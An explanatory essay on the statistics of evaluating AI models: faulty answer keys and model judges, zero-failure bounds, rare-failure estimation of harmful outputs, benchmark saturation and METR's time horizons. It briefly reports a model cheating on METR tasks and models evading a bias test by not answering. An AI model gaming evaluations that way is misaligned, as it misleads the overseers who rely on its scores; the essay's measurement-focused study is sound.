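Suppose that an answer key rejects 3% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. A model that errs on 20% of questions answers 80% correctly, and the key rejects 3% of those, or 2.4% of all questions. The evaluator records failures on 22.4% of questions, and about 11% of those failures (2.4 ÷ 22.4) are spurious. In general, if the model's true error rate is e and the key rejects a share r of right answers, the spurious share of recorded failures is

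r(1 − e) ÷ [e + r(1 − e)].

With r fixed at 3%, the share grows quickly as the model improves:

| True error rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

The answer key is equally faulty in every row, but its faults hardly matter for the weakest model. For the model that errs 1% of the time, a developer who reads through the failures to find weaknesses will mostly find mistakes in the key, and may get used to dismissing failures, including those that are the model's own mistakes. The last two models' scores differ by only one point, so the evaluator can't tell from the scores alone that only the last model is perfect.

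A perfect score is a bad sign if the answer key contains errors, because a model can only get one by reproducing them. OpenAI began to suspect contamination of SWE-bench Verified partly because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible as written.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this pattern in six physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields and decided whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed the model for only four.

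Many of the grader's mistakes were simple. One PHYBench problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are the same number, but the grading program compared how the two formulas were written and gave the model no credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on PHYBench. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol was very slightly ahead, with both at about 90%. Unlike in FrontierMath, the faulty oracle had changed the ranking as well as the scores.

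The 148 spurious failures out of 152 probably overstate how common spurious failures usually are. To save the physicists' time, Ansari and colleagues had them look only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. A wrong key produces a failure on every attempt, whereas a model's own mistakes may vary between attempts, so selecting questions this way favours those with wrong keys.

An audit that checks only failed answers can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses any wrong answers that passed, so its corrections can only raise the model's score. To estimate how many wrong answers passed, auditors also have to check a sample of the answers that passed.

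### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined patches that had passed the tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 bug reports, and decide whether they would accept each one into the project. The maintainers were not told whether a patch came from a person or an AI, though they could sometimes have guessed.

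The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only about 68% of them, so human judgments are evidently noisy too. METR therefore divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

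Half is not the rate of false passes, because a maintainer can reject a patch that works. The reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality** means that the patch did not fix the bug or had bugs of its own. These are rejections for incorrectness.
- **Breaks other code** means that the patch damaged something else in the project. These also concern correctness.
- **Code quality** means that the patch was verbose, say, or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch can behave perfectly well.

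The maintainers rejected patches for all three kinds of reasons, and the mix varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that both passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now faulted only for code quality. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the maintainers found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug.

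The study covers one benchmark, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. METR claims only that the benchmark score overstates how often the agents wrote acceptable patches, not that AI agents are incapable of writing them.

METR also had maintainers look at a few patches that had failed the tests. Of 27 bug reports, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark can both be right, because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI looked at problems that were hard for o3 and counted those whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted cases where the tests had actually rejected one, in a small sample that was neither random nor limited to hard problems.

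### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

The maintainers were experts on their own code, but as AI models improve, evaluators increasingly have to assess answers they could not have produced. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's sums but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics.

Evaluators often use another language model to judge outputs, which is faster and cheaper than using an expert. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can predict what people will like, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate on questions people get wrong, because a judge can agree with people by sharing their mistakes. Other experiments from that year found that GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred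 answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers half as long. Newer models may no longer have this bias, but an evaluator would have to test for it.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They cleaned up a set of mathematics olympiad problems, collected answers from five models, and had two other models, GPT-5 mini and the older Omni-Judge, grade them against the answer key. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Excluding cases where the benchmark itself was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they examined.

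Its usual mistake was failing to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one problem, the stored answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had given n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. Showing that the two agree for every n requires a proof, so the judge has to do some mathematics. This may be why the two judges' scores differed more on harder problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was about 3 percentage points on the easiest problems and 12 on the hardest.

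A stronger judge can still be wrong when the answer key is wrong. Another problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed only four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general condition that includes others, such as 9 and 2 (17 divides 85), and the mathematicians confirmed that its answer was right. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. The mathematicians checked only the answers on which the two judges disagreed, so they would not have seen any wrong answers that both accepted.

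Checking work is often easier than producing it, which gives some hope that weak judges can supervise strong models. Someone who could never factor a 300-digit number can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. A manager who can't speed up a program can time the new version. Mathematical proofs can be just as easy to check if the author writes them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. Epoch AI uses Lean for a benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems because checking proofs in ordinary prose is extremely laborious. The computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to check that the statement matches the original problem. Epoch had an AI translate 18 of the statements and warns that errors may remain.

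For other tasks, checking is about as hard as doing the work. Huyen notes that a person may need to read a book to judge whether a summary of it is accurate. Claims that something does not exist are especially hard to check. An engineer can confirm a security hole that a model reports in a program by breaking in, but to check a report that there are no holes, the engineer has to search for them, which is the task the model was supposed to do.

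FrontierMath shows how easily people can mistake matching an answer key for being correct. Its designers chose problems with answers that a script could check automatically. The script worked as intended, but it could only compare a model's answer with the stored one. Checking whether the stored answer was right required solving the problem.

AI models can help find such faults, as they did for Epoch, and OpenAI argues that better models make benchmark errors easier to detect. But in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agents and the engineers differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

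## How much a run without failures shows

Suppose that the oracle never makes a mistake and that the tester draws every input at random from those the system will receive in use. Even under these assumptions, which often don't hold, a run without failures only puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, and that limit is usually higher than people expect.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system's failure probability is p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on 1% of inputs has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests, so 500 passes are good evidence that p is below 1%. But a system that fails on 0.1% of inputs has a 61% chance of passing them all.

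Statisticians often set the limit at the failure probability that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For long runs this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Passes without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
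| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. Even if its tests had no errors and its problems were a random sample of real work, a model with a perfect score could still fail 6,000 times a day if it were used a million times a day. To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million passes without a failure.

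The bound is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the run, and the true rate may be much lower. A perfect system and one that fails once in 100,000 uses would both almost certainly pass 500 tests, so passing gives almost no evidence of which one was tested.

The 95% also describes the method rather than the particular system. It means that a system with a failure probability above the bound would pass every test less than one time in 20. This matters when a developer tests many versions and reports the best. If 20 versions each fail on 0.6% of inputs, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes all 500 tests.

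With a language model, chance affects the answer as well as the choice of question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 requests that the models should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took a single answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the most cautious of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

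### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure probabilities far below one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of the kind that aircraft software has to meet, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. A tester who runs the software until it fails once should therefore expect to wait this long:

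| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. To lower the 95% bound to the required level, the testers would need a run without failures that is three times as long, or about 3.4 million years on one copy.

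A requirement this strict can make sense. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a limit ten times looser, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and the system is likely to be one of many on board.

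### What a prior belief would have to supply

Passengers don't care about confidence bounds as such. They want to know how likely the system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior belief (what an observer thought before the test) with the test result. Their observer starts from ignorance, treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible, and then sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing:

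1. At a rate of λ, the chance of a clean run of length t₀ is e^(−λt₀).
2. The observer's new belief about λ is therefore proportional to e^(−λt₀), so low rates have become more plausible than high ones.
3. The chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt) at any given rate. Averaging this over the new belief gives t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one and a one in 11 chance of another 10,000. For the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to be as low as 10⁻⁹, the run without failures has to be about 10¹⁰ hours long, which is the same figure Butler and Finelli give.

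The same reasoning applies to separate tests. If every failure probability is equally plausible before testing, then after n passes the chance that the next m inputs also pass is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). A model that has passed 500 tests therefore has about one chance in 2,000 of handling the next million uses without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic to assume an observer starts out this ignorant, and that another common way of representing ignorance gives no usable answer when there have been no failures. They then looked at what an observer with real prior beliefs would need. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours. One observer who would accept the system gave it a 45.8% chance before the test, and the test raised this to 50%. Another started at 49.9%.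 In both cases the observer's confidence came almost entirely from the prior belief, so that belief needs evidence of its own.

An engineer can build a bridge to carry twice the expected load and be fairly sure that it will carry the expected load. Software has no such margin, because a program can be right on an extreme input and wrong on a milder one.

A developer's track record is also evidence, but it adds confidence slowly. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The assumption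 seems especially doubtful for an AI model trained on different data, by different methods, from its predecessors. Combining several kinds of evidence would help, though Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest.

### Diminishing returns

So far the system has stayed the same throughout the test. In practice, developers repair faults as they find them, and the system improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, and used a statistical model to estimate its mean time to failure after each repair:

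| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | about 70 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from only one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini consistently observed the same law of diminishing returns in their work.

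Some faults cause failures much more often than others, and testing tends to find those first. A program might have three faults, which cause failures once in 100 uses, once in 10,000 and once in a million. A tester will typically find the first after about 100 tests, the second after about 10,000 and the third after about a million. The third repair takes 10,000 times as much testing as the first and prevents one ten-thousandth as many failures. In real programs, the failure rates can differ even more. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

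One main reason better systems are harder to evaluate is that they fail less often, and failures carry most of the information about a failure rate. To measure the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a tester needs to see roughly 100 failures. That takes about 900 tests if the system fails 10% of the time, and about 10,000 if it fails 1% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes 10 million tests at a failure rate of one in 100,000.

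Butler and Finelli used six programs from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how failure probability falls as faults are repaired. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The extended line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take an expected 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend stays the same far beyond the data.

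It also assumes that repairs work. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except running the repaired program for a long time. The problem is worse for language models, because further training to remove one fault can change the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the tests that the old version passed are only indirect evidence about the new one.

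### Testing faster

The 1.14 million years assume that testing runs no faster than use. If the tester can try inputs much more quickly than the system will meet them, the wait is shorter. Butler and Finelli give a formula for the expected testing time:

testing time = R × K × t ÷ P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time in use, t is the length of the mission, and P is the permitted failure probability. With R at a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that receives an input a minute needs 1,900 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days.

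So accelerated testing works for systems that act rarely and run quickly. It would have worked for the Pentium, where a tester needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of hitting the fault, which takes seven and a half hours at a million divisions a second. It doesn't help with flight control software, which already has to respond many times a second in normal use. Butler and Finelli also point out that systems with more time per input usually do more computation with it, and that judging an output may take longer than producing it.

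Language models fall between these cases. If an answer takes ten seconds, three million answers take nearly a year on one copy of a model but about eight hours on a thousand copies. Someone still has to judge the answers. The approach fails for agents that work on long tasks, because three million day-long tasks would take a thousand copies about eight years.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes large-scale testing of this kind. The company removes the last answer from recent conversations with an existing model and has the new model write a replacement. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, covering 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, although the worst errors were around tenfold. The method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in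 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), notes that most tests before release provide limited evidence of how often unwanted behaviour will occur.

### Testing the hard cases more heavily

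A tester who knows where failures are likely can look there first. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that a model fails on one in 1,000 of these and never on the rest. Overall, it fails on one in 100,000 inputs. To see 100 failures, the tester needs about 10 million random inputs but only about 100,000 hard ones. The tester then divides the failure rate on hard inputs by 100 to get the overall rate.

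The general method is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that contains more hard cases than P, the distribution in actual use, and weights each failure by P/Q. An input that is 50 times as common under Q as under P gets a weight of 1/50, so the weighted average still estimates the failure rate in actual use.

Kim and colleagues tried this on school arithmetic problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on particular values. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures were on versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. A program learned over ten rounds which values caused failures and tested them more often. This reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by less than ten in most cases and not at all in a few. The models were small, and each answer was a majority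 vote over several attempts, which makes failures more consistent and therefore easier to target.

Importance sampling needs some observed failures to learn where failures occur. When a model had no failures in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could report only the ordinary zero-failure bound of 5.3 failures per million, which is higher than 3 per million because they used a 99% interval. Importance sampling is therefore least useful after a run without failures, unless the tester knows from another source which inputs are likely to cause them.

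The tester's idea of what is hard can also be wrong. If the "easy" inputs in the example failed once in 100,000 times, a tester who skipped them would report only half the true failure rate. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by adding some randomly drawn inputs, but finding rare failures among those takes as many tests as before.

Other researchers keep the question fixed and look for rare answers. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. They matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces,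 a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate can collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and put more effort into unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

Even a perfect estimate of the probability that a model will answer one question harmfully may not apply to another question. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift this probability by several orders of magnitude.

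Another approach divides a rare event into stages. If one input in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and one in ten of those an endless one, then one input in 1,000 produces an endless answer, and the tester never has to estimate a probability lower than one in ten. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate the probability of excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 tests. The method needs a scale on which answers get gradually worse, and would probably miss a failure that has no milder versions. The researchers generated their questions artificially, and say that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

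### Extrapolating from near failures

A pass that was nearly a failure is more worrying than a comfortable one, but the zero-failure bound counts them equally. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to predict failures that testing has not yet produced. Hydrologists do something similar when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method has four steps:

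1. For each test question, estimate the probability p that the model gives the unwanted answer, even if it has never actually done so.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. The theory of extreme values suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
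4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n questions.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method by forecasting the results for up to 90,000 questions from samples of 100 to 1,000. In one set of experiments, on requests for dangerous information, the forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The average error across the first set was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the direction of the error matters because an underestimate can hide a real failure, whereas an overestimate causes false alarms or wastes auditors'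 effort.

This forecast is far more informative than a count of passes. After 900 clean tests, the zero-failure bound still allows up to 300 failures in 90,000 uses. But the forecast needs assumptions that the bound doesn't. The line has to stay straight beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues checked this only up to a thousand times the size of the test set. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, so they did not study users who change their questions to get around the model's refusals.

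Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method did badly on real messages people had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply to any of a set of messages marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, they extended the line from 250 messages to 2,050, only about an eightfold increase, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but it was not the worst.

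A test set can also lack an entire kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a kind of message that makes a model misbehave and occurs once in a hundred million messages. A test of a million messages would probably include none, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on ordinary messages is unrelated to its behaviour on these rare ones, no extrapolation from the ordinary messages can predict the misbehaviour.

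One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error in two artificial settings, by a factor of 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret and by a factor of 14 in a small grid with hidden traps. However, the training used examples of the rare inputs, so a developer would already have to know roughly what to look for.

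### Requiring less of each part

Designers can also avoid needing such extreme reliability from any one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines from around 1991, which did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called upon. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure support a claim of one failure in 10,000. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to reduce the overall risk further.

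A second mechanism helps less if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the first. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, independently of each other, both fail on only one in 100 million. But different teams tend to find the same inputs difficult. Suppose that all the failures of both programs fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, and that each program independently fails on 1% of those. Each still fails on one input in 10,000, but both fail on one in a million, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs did find an improvement over single programs, but much less than independence would give. Measuring how often both programs fail requires testing the combined system for very rare failures, which the second program was supposed to make unnecessary.

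## Benchmarks that stop distinguishing strong models

Developers also learn most from failures when they use benchmarks to compare models. When the leading models all score near the top, each has failed only a few questions, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better. The scores also no longer put an upper limit on what the models can do, because a model that solves every task in a benchmark might be able to solve much harder ones.

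Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires the best models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the best models all score about 30% and much higher scores seem attainable, the benchmark has stagnated but is not saturated.

### How many questions it takes to separate two models

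Suppose that one model answers 98% of questions correctly and another 99%. The second makes half as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to its users, but on 500 questions the difference is only 10 failures against 5. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

which here is 0.77 percentage points. The gap of one point is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as real. If 98% and 99% are the true success rates, a comparison on 500 questions will reach that level only about a quarter of the time.

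The evaluator needs about 2,300 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A halving of mistakes is far easier to detect between weaker models. If one model fails half the questions and another fails a quarter, about 55 questions per model are enough.

The evaluator can save some effort by giving both models the same questions and looking only at those that exactly one of them gets right. The saving depends on how far their mistakes coincide:

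| Share of the 99% model's mistakes that the 98% model also makes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| No more than chance | about 2,300 |
| Half | about 1,600 |
| All | about 800 |

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove every kind of error. MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to genetics, is large enough to detect small differences. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The last two scores differ by more than four standard errors. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. Results also depend on how each developer runs the test. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that trivial changes of format, such as labelling the options (1)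 instead of (A), could change accuracy by about 5%.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated e^(−R²). This index is 1 when the two models have the same score and close to 0 when the gap is much larger than its standard error. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation.

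That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, so a benchmark of 500 questions counts as about 22. If its best model scores 98% and its fifth-best 95%, the index is 0.74, although the gap is 2.6 standard errors by the ordinary formula, which uses all 500 questions. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The index also doesn't take into account how high the scores are, so on some of the 29, scores may have stalled below the maximum.

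Many designers keep their test questions private in the hope that a benchmark will distinguish strong models for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between private and public benchmarks in this respect, but they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones.

Saturation can also mean that models have mastered a skill, if the benchmark really measures it. Evaluators have to check this, because a model can get an ideal score for other reasons. Anthropic once found that some of its models scored exactly 0, meaning no bias, on a test of social stereotypes because they were not answering the questions at all.

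### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. That score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, so the corrections probably account for a small part of the final jump.

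The tier was always too small for fine comparisons. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 original problems, and Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can access and 55% of the withheld ones, and Epoch did not consider even that gap statistically significant.

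Astra's score corresponds to one failure in 43 problems. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, the result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of almost 11%. A later model can beat Astra by at most one problem.

### Longer tasks and METR's time horizon

For AI agents, a harder test usually means a longer task. METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals are paid to do most of the tasks, and the times of those who succeed are averaged. METR then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.

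In a simple version of this curve, the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, so a model with a horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer. On five 16-hour tasks, a model with a horizon of 20 hours would solve about three on average, and a model with a horizon of 60 hours about four, so the estimate can depend on a single task.

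This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more for models with the longest horizons. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

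Some critics think the intervals were too wide even before this. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. That is a fair complaint about the size of the suite, but a test can separate two models even if their intervals overlap. When both models attempt the same tasks, luck in the choice of tasks widens both intervals but partly cancels out of the comparison.

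A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Evaluators will have to check whether difficulty also rises unevenly across any new, longer tasks.

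Extending the scale is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it. A hundred such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $2.4 million in wages alone. Even short questions can take a lot of work to write. The test of social stereotypes that misled Anthropic took eight people roughly two person-years of work, spread over about six months.

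Tests also take longer to run. METR's evaluation of about 1,000 runs usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to repair broken tasks and check for cheating. According to The Information, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, so evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

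All these figures are for a 50% success rate, which few people would accept from a system they relied on. METR says that measuring the horizon at a 99% success rate would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models clearly have room to improve on this task, but no script could have scored it,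 so METR needed its own experts to read the designs.

### From "it cannot" to "it will not"

Saturation also removes one of the simplest arguments that a model is safe. If a model fails easy versions of a dangerous task even though the testers tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't do the real task. For example, a low score on a test of breaking into software can support the claim that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack.

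A high score on a cybersecurity test does not establish that a model can carry out a real attack. The test problems may be tidier than those in a real attack, which might also require weeks of planning and a way to avoid detection. But the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is incapable. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, so any argument that Astra is safe to release must rest on other evidence.

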